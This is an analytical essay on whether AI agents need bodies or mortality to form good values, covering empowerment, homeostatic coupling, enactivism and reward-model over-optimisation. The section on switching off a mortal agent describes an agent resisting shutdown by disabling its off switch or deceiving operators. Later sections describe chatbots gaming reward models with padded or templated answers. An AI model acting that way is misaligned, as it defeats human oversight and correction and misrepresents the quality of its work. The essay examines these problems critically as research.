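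Christov-Moore and colleagues describe empowerment, roughly the range of options open to an agent, as a proxy for being prepared, and being prepared as a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. A corkscrew, for example, is usually worth having even for someone with no wine. But people also give up options when they plant a field or promise to look after a relative, and an agent that valued only its options would do these things only if they led to more options. Christov-Moore and colleagues can reply that empowerment is only a means of staying alive, so the agent's bodily needs decide which options count. That makes the proposal more sensible, but then the agent's values come from those needs, and empowerment is a strategy for meeting them.

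### From options to general knowledge

Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, a co-author of Yiu's paper, for the claim that keeping options open leads to causal knowledge. Yiu and colleagues argue that empowerment and causal knowledge increase together. Knowing that X causes Y means knowing that changing X would change Y, and such relations give an agent control. They cite experiments from the 1970s in which a ribbon joined a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Three-month-old babies learned to kick to make the mobile move. In a later study, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement to enjoy but would help them find out what their kicks did.

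Their own experiment tested generalisation directly by showing 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three imaginary machines that turned stars into other stars. One machine always made stars of the same size, another made stars that matched the size of the slot they went into, and the third made stars of random sizes. Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the machine that matched stars to slots. Among adults, 81% chose it, compared with 46% of children and the 33% expected from guessing among the three machines. Many participants could also apply what they had learned to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness.

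People evidently can use a controllable and varied relation to produce results they have never seen. But these participants learned about the machines by watching a demonstration, and they had nothing to lose if they chose badly. The children showed no clear preference when asked which machine they would like to keep to play with. Yiu and colleagues say a formal bridge between empowerment and causal learning would still be very desirable.

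A theorem from Google DeepMind gives firmer support for part of the claim. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof extracts this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with unknown probability P. The experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals for 100 pulls, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a competent agent chooses the more likely one. As k increases, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is near 100 × P, which reveals the probability its behaviour is based on.

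The error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if n = 51 and 0.05 if n = 201. Agents that can plan further must therefore have more accurate models. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model at all.

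The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it applies only to worlds in which nothing is irreversible and nobody dies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings, but keeps this assumption. Richens and colleagues mention death once, suggesting that animals may have had to succeed at some tasks on the first attempt because failure would have killed them, and that this would have required a good model. If so, death is one possible reason for an agent to become competent, and anything else that made it equally competent would work just as well.

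Rare dangers are another problem. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit on the error at n = 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still behave as though the event never happened. If the event is fatal, a mortal agent needs to know about it but cannot learn about it by trial and error. Pilots practise recovering from a stall in a simulator because they can crash there and try again. Vulnerability may give an agent a stronger reason to learn, but the agent may not survive the mistakes that would teach it the most.

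A drive to stay alive does not always lead to broad knowledge; a clam, for example, survives by closing its shell. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment was not designed to make agents explore, because an agent that already has many options may have little incentive to learn about the rest of the world. Engineers can add curiosity separately. The method in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) first learns a causal model from data, then uses empowerment to guide the exploration that improves it.

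Christov-Moore and colleagues give another reason to expect mortal agents to adapt. They suggest that an agent that predicts a threat to its survival and cannot remove it should enter a stress-like state, which would make its habits and its model of the world easier to revise. This is plausible for animals, but a program with nothing at stake can also learn faster when its predictions fail. The same difficulty arose with the digit-reading network that controlled its own learning rate.

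Even a perfect causal model could predict that closing a valve will stop a patient's breathing without representing this as bad. That evaluation has to come from the agent's values, so an agent that predicts accurately in a new situation may still evaluate the outcome badly.

### Why protect anybody else?

Christov-Moore and colleagues say that protecting others becomes "instrumentally valuable" to an agent when its future options depend on them. A robot that depends on a technician for repairs has a reason to keep the technician healthy, but it loses that reason if another robot learns to do the repairs. This kind of reason is also weakest for the people care robots are supposed to serve, since a bedridden patient can do little for the robot's survival.

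Giving one agent more options can also leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. If there is only one key, a helper who gives it to one agent leaves the other locked in. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that one agent's empowerment can limit another's, but argue that selfish strategies often fail in the long run because cooperation lets agents reach futures that none could reach alone. This argument is most convincing when the agents have roughly equal power. Farmers and cattle also depend on each other, but farmers have far more power and protect their cattle only until they sell them for meat.

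The proposal includes a second route to care, meant to go beyond self-interest. A vulnerable agent does not fully control its own body, so it has no sharp boundary between itself and everything else. It may come to treat anything it can reliably predict and coordinate with, including other agents, as part of itself. This might explain why people warm to someone who moves in time with them. But predictability and ease of coordination are the wrong basis for care. An agent that relied on them could care more about a wheelchair than the person in it, because the wheelchair is more predictable. It could also make people more predictable by restricting what they do.

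Engineers can also directly give an agent the goal of increasing people's options. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, this is appealing because an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess what the person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's empowerment given how a robot behaves, so the measure can reflect whether the robot gets in the way. Neither approach requires the assistant to be mortal.

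### Agents that share a partner's hunger

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, contains the experiments most relevant to care. Its simulations are modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it gets food.

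Some agents could observe the partner's energy but had a drive that depended only on their own. They rarely passed any food. Other agents had a drive that included half of the partner's:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

These agents often passed food, and both stayed fed. This is unsurprising because, with coupling, feeding a partner whose energy is low reduces a well-fed agent's own expected drive. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Passing the food gives the well-fed agent a 10% chance of becoming low itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.95 ≈ 0.3. The partner's recovery lowers the agent's drive by 0.5 × 2.95 ≈ 1.5 if the two are coupled, but has no effect on it otherwise.

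In a harder version, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. It could not read the partner's energy directly. It saw an "expression", a set of five numbers produced from the partner's energy by a fixed rule, and learned to interpret this by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. Yoshida and Man measured how many steps the pair survived:

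| What the agent did with the partner's expression | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| observed it | 356 |
| interpreted it and observed the result | 342 |
| interpreted it and added the partner's need to its own drive | 2,147 |
| did this and also observed the partner | 2,625 to 2,812 |

A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the observers evidently gave it little or no help.

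Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these results to support their proposal. But the reward in this kind of model is the fall in drive, so coupling makes it equal to the agent's own relief plus half of its partner's relief. Yoshida and Man put care for the partner into the reward, and the agents learned to act on it. An earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), concludes that helping requires some motive beyond each agent's own homeostasis, which counts against the idea that self-maintenance alone produces care. An agent with no needs of its own, rewarded only for its partner's relief, would be a useful control and would have even less reason to keep the food.

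Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulated agent that gave up some of its own freedom to move so that a pet could move around more. The agent was built to maximise the variety of actions and states in its model of the situation, and it did this for the pet when the model included the pet's states. Here too, the pet's freedom was part of what the agent was maximising.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, argues that coupling differs from a social reward. Sanyal's agent chooses actions only by their predicted effects on its own internal state, which the partner's distress disturbs. In a one-step task, the agent passed its food only if the coupling strength was above about 0.91, and it ended with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79. In a longer task, it helped at much lower strengths, but stopped when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or gave it false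 information about the partner. When living and moving used more energy, it did not help at any strength tested.

Sanyal is right that the two designs work differently inside. For instance, an agent that registers another's distress as its own might respond to it in situations for which nobody had written a social reward. But Sanyal chose to include the coupling and set its strength, and says the results are not evidence of empathy. Evolution presumably coupled parents to their young in a similar way. If so, an engineer who wants a caring robot could copy the coupling without putting the robot in danger of death.

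One of Yoshida and Man's experiments came closer to testing whether shared vulnerability is enough. Two agents moved around a field, and at every step each had a small chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Each could therefore expect to need help eventually, but agents without coupling still did not learn to help. This is only weak evidence against the argument from mutual dependence, because the agents were too short-sighted for a fair test. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a reward 2,000 steps away is worth 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths of its full value. The agents also lost little by dying, because an agent rewarded for relief has almost nothing more to gain once it is comfortable. Repeating the experiment with agents that look much further ahead and lose more by dying would be a better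 test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' claim.

Having bodies gave the coupled agents one clear benefit. They could interpret a partner's expression because they had learned what their own expressions meant. This worked because both agents turned energy into expressions by the same rule. A robot with a low battery would not look like a hungry person, so its own experience might teach it much less about people.

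### Switching off a mortal agent

For an agent that values its future options, permanent shutdown is the worst possible outcome because it leaves none. Such an agent would have a reason to disable its off switch or deceive someone who planned to use it. This conflict is inherent in the proposal, because the drive that keeps the agent from walking off a cliff would also make it resist its operators. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) similarly recommends that embodied agents prioritise their continued existence and their bonds with people, but adds that they would still need oversight.

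Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge the risk but respond that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world might be more dangerous if it had no stake in it. They also suggest that vulnerable agents might accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. They expect mortal agents to be cautious about anything irreversible, which would deter them from the drastic gambles that make powerful AI dangerous.

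The comparison with agents that have no stake is partly reasonable. An agent without a body may also resist shutdown, since it cannot finish its task once switched off. But its designers can at least try to give it a task that ends or that includes stopping when told, whereas a mortal agent's basic purpose is to keep existing. The hope about shared priorities is weaker still, because two agents that both want to survive may conflict if only one of them can survive.

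Caution about irreversible acts would help if the agent cared about what was irreversible for people. But if the argument is right, the agent learns to protect its own future options. Burning down a library can't be undone, but it might not reduce the options of a robot that never uses books.

Designers could reduce the conflict by making shutdown temporary and letting the agent learn that it always restarts. The agent would then have much less reason to resist being paused, but it would also lose some of the mortality that was supposed to make it care.

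### Good for whom?

The proposal is related to an older philosophical view, the enactive approach, which holds that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, define value by how much a situation helps or threatens a process that keeps itself going, could break down, and makes the system a distinct individual. The clearest example is a living cell, which constantly rebuilds its own parts. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps sustain this process, whereas nothing is good or bad for a stone, because a stone doesn't have to do anything to continue existing.

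Di Paolo and colleagues use this definition to argue against values that evolution or a designer has built in. Suppose a mutation produced an animal with the internal rule "poison is good". The animal would seek out poison and die, so the rule would not have made poison good for it. They also describe a patient whose body adapts to rising doses of a drug until stopping the drug would be fatal. The change in the body has made the drug good for the patient, with no need for a built-in rule. But they do not reduce all value to survival. A smoker's habit can sustain itself while damaging the body, and they leave open how such competing values fit together in one self.

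One of their simulations concerns the kind of learned value signal at issue here. A two-wheeled robot with two light sensors evolved to drive towards a light and to produce a signal that rose as it approached. The signal went up when the left sensor detected light and down when the right one did. This was accurate because of how the robot moved. On its way to the light, it kept the light in view of its left sensor and saw it less and less with the right. The researchers then let the robot's movements change to maximise the signal. The robot ended up avoiding the light in a large circle, because the signal was a good measure of success only for the original way of moving.

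This is over-optimisation in a very small system. Di Paolo and colleagues take it as evidence against separating the part of an agent that evaluates behaviour from the part that produces it, though they accept that a separate evaluator can work when behaviour stays within narrow limits. Another possible remedy is to keep checking the signal against the actual distance to the light, which requires measuring that distance but does not require an agent whose survival is at risk.

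Their alternative was a robot whose artificial neurons adjusted their connections to keep their own activity within a target range. When the researchers swapped its left and right sensors, a change it had never experienced, the robot at first drove away from the light but over time began to approach it again. This is an impressive kind of generalisation. Di Paolo and colleagues describe the robot's internal stability as a minimal identity that maintains itself. But stable neurons have no natural connection with light. The robot kept its neurons stable and approached light because artificial evolution had selected for both together, so the result also fits the opposing view that selection can give an internal signal its purpose.

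On that view, a heart is for pumping blood because pumping caused hearts to spread, and a heart that does not pump is defective. Training can give a machine's internal states functions in the same way, by keeping those that help it succeed and changing those that do not. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, because training shapes their outputs according to their consequences. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a related case about language models. They think an internal state can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

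An enactivist can reply that the selection view explains what a signal is for but not who benefits when it succeeds. When a smoke alarm fails to sound, it has malfunctioned, but the people asleep upstairs are the ones harmed. That seems right, but if the question is whether the alarm will detect a new kind of fire, the sleepers' interests provide a good enough standard, and the alarm needs no interests of its own. The selection view also has a weakness, because selection fixes a purpose only for the conditions in which it took place. The light-seeking robot's signal had a clear function, but its success still depended on a way of driving that later training removed.

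### What could matter to a machine

Some people who argue that AI agents need bodies ask whether a machine could feel anything. Damasio argues that feelings are the experience of how well one's own body is regulating its life processes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with the way the brain constantly tries to predict and control the state of a living body. If they are right, pain is bad and relief is good for a creature because it has a life to maintain, and a program that only calculates a score has neither pain nor relief.

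Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it does. If damage produces a state that disrupts other activity, drives an agent to escape and changes what it learns, that state might therefore be pain, whether it occurs in cells or circuits. Critics usually object that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, and functionalists usually answer that a simulated calculation still gives the right sum. No experiment with simulated drives has settled whether a simulated feeling would be a real feeling or only a model of one.

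Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that good and bad feelings are based on changes in an agent's predicted chance of staying out of terminal states. A program with a simulated body could calculate those changes, so the account is less biological than it first appears. They do not say that the calculation would be enough for feeling, but a functionalist might. In that case, some fairly simple software would be a candidate for moral concern. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about the moral status of an agent with a comparable internal signal.

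If the proposal succeeded in its stronger aim, to "teach a 'what' what it is to be a 'who'", it would create agents that could be harmed. Exposing thousands of them to damage in training would then need the kind of justification people demand for animal experiments, whether or not mortality improved the agents' judgement.

A value signal can be reliable even when the agent has nothing at stake. An automatic insulin pump measures a diabetic's blood sugar and adjusts the dose. It may cope well with a meal the patient has never eaten before, because it responds to the meal's measured effect on blood sugar. The feedback comes from the patient's body, and a bad dose would not harm the pump. Conversely, an agent whose life is at stake can still choose badly. A castaway desperate for water may drink from the sea, which makes the thirst worse.

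## Reward models trained on human preferences

The reward models that engineers use to train chatbots have nothing at stake, like the insulin pump, but they usually don't receive measured results as the pump does. Researchers have closely studied how these models' scores become unreliable, so we can ask whether the lack of a body contributes.

### From choices to scores

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chipmaker Nvidia built a reward model. The team gathered 82,000 pairs of answers, each labelled to show which was better. About 46,000 pairs came from public collections of human ratings. The team made the rest by giving a stronger language model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and pairing its answer with a better one from a weaker model. They then took a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network)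 and added a final layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score.

Training makes the scores predict the choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the standard formula is:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If the rater chooses A, training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the remaining 0.27. If the rater chooses B, training moves the scores the other way in proportion to 0.73, almost three times as strongly.

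To train the chatbot, engineers have it write several answers to each prompt and make the high-scoring ones more likely. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training maximises the average of:

score − λ × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

If λ = 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the chatbot's answers is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point.

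Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the score, because it leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The distribution of selected answers differs from the chatbot's usual distribution by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

### More score, less quality

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the thousands of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then selected answers that scored well on the smaller models, or trained a language model to produce such answers, and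 checked the results with the large model.

For best-of-n sampling, they found that true quality followed this law:

true quality = d(α − βd), where d = √(KL divergence)

The number α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the small model's errors pull it down later. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the law gives:

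| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In the last row, the highest-scoring of 24 million answers is no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the law using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

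Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different law, d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, so leaving out the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. The penalty for drifting didn't prevent it in Gao and colleagues' experiments either. It had the same effect as stopping training early: at a given distance from the starting model, quality was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

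Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone would not make quality fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus noise, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, but choosing answers with higher scores would still improve quality.

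The same rise and fall appears with a newer kind of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a language model as the judge. The judge, which had not been trained on the researchers' own preference pairs, checked each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company graded answers to 1,000 separate medical questions, using criteria written by doctors.

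Both grades rose at first. The stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's grade for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's grade fell about 22 points from its peak. By then every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Both judges are language models, so neither grade measures patients' health. But a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make its grade rise and then fall, and the empty templates are unlikely to be good answers that it graded too low.

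Unfamiliar prompts cause problems, as unfamiliar answers do. When Wang, Lee and colleagues trained chatbots on prompts unlike those in their preference data, training often became unstable or collapsed. They therefore reused prompts from that data and left out mathematics, where the reward model was less reliable than checking the answer directly.

Training went better with a larger reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the chatbot raised its score largely by writing longer answers, and training needed a drift penalty and other measures to stay stable. With a 72-billion-parameter model, training needed none of these measures. The smaller model had scored 92% on a standard test of reward models and the larger one 95%, so the scores gave little indication of how differently the two would behave in training. Neither model had a body, so the difference must have come from their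 size and what they had already learned from text.

### What is missing from the score

Salt-deprived rats and robots with battery gauges have several things that a typical preference reward model lacks:

1. It has no input for anyone's current state, such as hunger, illness or how much the reader already knows.
2. No later consequence corrects its scores.
3. Its scores have no point of "enough".
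4. It does not update after its own training ends.

Gao and colleagues' experiment is a useful control for the role of the body, because a reward model took the place of the human judge. The smaller reward models were still poor substitutes for it under heavy optimisation. Over-optimisation can therefore arise from a learner's limited capacity and data, even when neither the judge nor the learner has a body.

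This control can't rule out other problems that do involve bodies. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If raters approve advice that later makes its readers ill, a reward model can match the raters' judgments perfectly and still give that advice a high score.

Because the reward model has no input for a person's state, it gives an answer the same score for everyone. Suppose three quarters of raters are beginners who prefer a long explanation, and the rest are experts who prefer a short one. To predict their choices, the model has to make σ(r_long − r_short) = 0.75, so the long explanation scores about 1.1 points higher. A chatbot trained on this score will give long explanations to experts too. The simulated agent that stored one average value for salt had the same problem.

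*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result that choices between two answers cannot reveal the mixture of preferences behind them, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Collecting more two-answer comparisons would therefore not fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which reducing many context-dependent values to one number gives the same score to very different answers.

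A reward model does not need a body to receive the missing information about the reader. The prompt can say that the reader is an expert, or include a diabetic's latest blood sugar reading. But the reward model also has to give higher scores to answers that use this information. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model met only 31% of the criteria about taking context into account after training. A version trained on the same kind of prompts with a less exploitable reward met 44%. This evidence is only suggestive, because a smaller model showed almost no such improvement.

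The reward model has no score that means "enough" because the formula predicts choices only from the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this leaves the reward's zero point undefined. In the homeostatic agents, by contrast, a drive of zero means that the agent needs nothing more.

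A rubric puts an upper limit on the score, because an answer can at most meet every criterion. That limit did not prevent a fall in quality in Yang and colleagues' medical run. The average reward on the training questions reached 98%, but quality on the separate questions fell.

The training method may be part of the reason. It compares the 16 answers to each prompt by subtracting their average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. If 15 answers score 100% and one scores 90%, the 15 each get +0.26 and the other gets −3.9. These numbers would be the same if the last answer had scored 50%. The method therefore corrects a trivial difference as strongly as a serious one, and stops only when all 16 scores are equal. Without giving the agent a body, an engineer could add a rule that treats any score above some level as good enough. The rule would require a target and a way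 to check it.

Yang and colleagues' own remedy also needed no new feedback from people or the world. At every training step they removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. With about half removed, the stronger judge's average grade late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Quality still declined after its peak, though by less, and they ran each setting only once. The improvement suggests that some of the damage came from using exactly the same reward at every step.

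### How far fresh labels help

One way to deal with unfamiliar answers is to collect new labels on them as the chatbot changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a larger reward model chose between new answers to 1,000 prompts, in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train the chatbot.

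After one round, pushing the chatbot far from its starting point made its true quality worse than the starting model's. After four rounds, its quality stayed above the starting model's, provided that each round restarted from the original chatbot. Keeping all the old labels along with the new ones gave the best results, but a reward model trained only on the newest labels, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse. The new labels therefore helped because they covered the relevant answers, not only because they added data.

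The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted similarly diminishing gains. They estimated that splitting the same total movement into k rounds adds βd log k to quality, so the second round adds 0.69βd but the fourth adds only 0.29βd. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's chatbot instead of starting again, the chatbot over-optimised in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth.

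Updating more often can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64 choices. Their system also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used this to pick informative pairs of answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a chatbot trained in the usual way on 200,000. Earlier methods with continual updates improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

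Without such updating, extra labels bring slow progress. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a chatbot can gain from M comparisons when it may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here, s is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The chatbot can at most pick the best relevant answer that someone has compared, and the quality of the best of N random draws grows only with the square root of log N.

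If every answer is relevant (p = 1) and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. In the model, each answer's quality is unrelated to every other's, which is unrealistic because real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. But when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew in roughly this way. Their proof assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out faster progress when a system chooses its questions based on earlier answers, as Asghari and colleagues' system does.

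These experiments all used a fixed model as the judge in place of human raters. The results show that new labels from the judge can bring a reward model closer to it, but not whether the judge was right. They are weaker evidence about real people, who get tired, disagree with one another and may come to like the new ways a chatbot finds to win their approval.

### The raters' bodies

A defender of preference training can reply that reward models do get feedback from bodies, indirectly, through the raters. The raters have been ill, burned their fingers and cooked bad meals, and these experiences influence which answers they choose. Someone who has had food poisoning may reject a recipe that leaves chicken half raw, and the reward model learns to give that recipe a low score without needing a body of its own. A chatbot trained with that reward model benefits from the rater's experience, much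 as a new can-collecting robot can be given values that another robot learned by running out of charge.

This is a good reply to the claim that each agent must suffer the consequences of its own actions, but preference labels can pass on only a little human experience. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the roughly 46,000 human choices behind Wang, Lee and colleagues' reward model carry less than six kilobytes, about as much as two pages of plain text. Most of what the model inherited from human experience must have come from the text its underlying language model had already been trained on. This fits the larger reward model's advantage.

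A reward model trained on human preferences also needs information about the current situation. A healthy rater's choices can teach it that dehydrated people need fluids, but the information that a particular user is dehydrated has to come from that user or a sensor.

Raters' bodies also don't help much if the raters judge too early. A rater who reads a recipe can be fooled by a confident description of a cake that will not rise, and a fresh label from the same rater will probably repeat the mistake. Signals from the gut can correct a misleading taste because they arrive after the meal. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a similar delay for chatbots that give advice. It warns that training on a customer's immediate satisfaction can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes about a purchase. In its method, the customer decides what to buy, a model simulates the outcome, and then a person or another language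 model gives feedback.

Simulating the outcome adds the missing information about consequences without giving the chatbot a body. This information is only as accurate as the simulation, and if the same language model gives the advice and predicts the results, it may make the same mistake in both. A report from a customer who had used the product for a month would be a better check, but it would arrive much later.

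Training on a narrow set of tasks can ruin behaviour elsewhere even when every reward is correct. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model with two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. One answered questions labelled "A" and refused those labelled "B", and the other did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, but only on questions labelled "A". Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled "B" fell from 40% to zero. They deliberately built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment is little evidence of how often such failures happen naturally. Neither a body nor a better reward model would have prevented this one, because the rewards were already accurate.

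An experiment with recipes could separate the value of consequences from the value of having a body. One group of raters would choose between recipes after only reading them, and a second group after cooking and eating them. A third group would read the second group's written reports before choosing. Researchers could train a reward model on the same number of choices from each group, optimise new recipes against each model, and have other people cook and eat them. If the second model's recipes turned out better than the first's, the consequences would have added information that raters missed when they only read the recipes. If the third model's recipes were as good as the second's, that information could be passed on in writing to raters who hadn't eaten the food.

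## Robots trained on rewards learned from video

Robotics researchers have run something close to the recipe experiment. They can train a robot to open a drawer using the score a network gives to a video of each attempt, then train the same robot using how far the drawer actually opened, and compare what it learns. The network is usually a vision-language model, which has no hand or motors and has learned about drawers from large numbers of images paired with text.

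Engineers want rewards learned from video because results are hard to measure outside a laboratory. A simulator tracks every object's position, but in a real kitchen somebody has to watch and label each attempt, or fit sensors to everything the robot handles.

### Scoring an attempt from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well vision-language models can score a robot's attempt at a task from video. The model receives the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, then scores the final state from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, 2 means some progress but not enough, 3 means good progress with a major requirement missed, 4 means only one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means the robot did everything in the instruction.

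They chose this scale after trying several kinds of reward on three simulated tasks. Robots trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward, while robots trained on a learned yes-or-no verdict did much worse. They also trained robots with reward models of varying accuracy, and found that a model's accuracy on unseen videos had a correlation of 0.83 with how well the robot performed. These reward models had learned from the same three tasks, so the test videos probably contained the same sorts of mistake that the robots later made. That similarity is harder to arrange when testing a general-purpose reward model.

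Most public robot videos show people demonstrating a task successfully, so a model trained on them sees very few failures. Lee and colleagues therefore made failures out of successes in two ways:

1. They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove is a success for that instruction, a partial success for putting the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure for cleaning the pot.
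2. They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

Another model checked that the score for each made-up example was right. Without these examples, the average error of the smaller of two reward models rose from 0.85 points to 1.45, even though its training data still included more than 7,000 attempts scored by people, many of them real failures. Those attempts all came from one type of robot. The made-up failures made almost no difference on new videos of that type, but they helped a great deal on videos of other types. Altered instructions and shortened videos were therefore more useful than real failures from a single type of robot for learning to recognise failure across many.

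### Errors across robots and scenes

The main test used 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, with scores checked by a person. None of the tasks had appeared in training. Lee and colleagues compared 22 models, and their own larger model came first with an average error of 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh at 0.91. The worst model's error was 1.61. If the five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

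The winner's average hides large differences between collections of videos:

| Robot | What it was doing | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| xArm | picking up and placing objects | 0.10 |
| xArm | kitchen tasks | 0.95 |
| two xArms | reaching for and unfolding a towel | 1.39 |
| Franka | pushing and turning objects | 0.40 |
| Franka | setting a table, making coffee | 1.20 |

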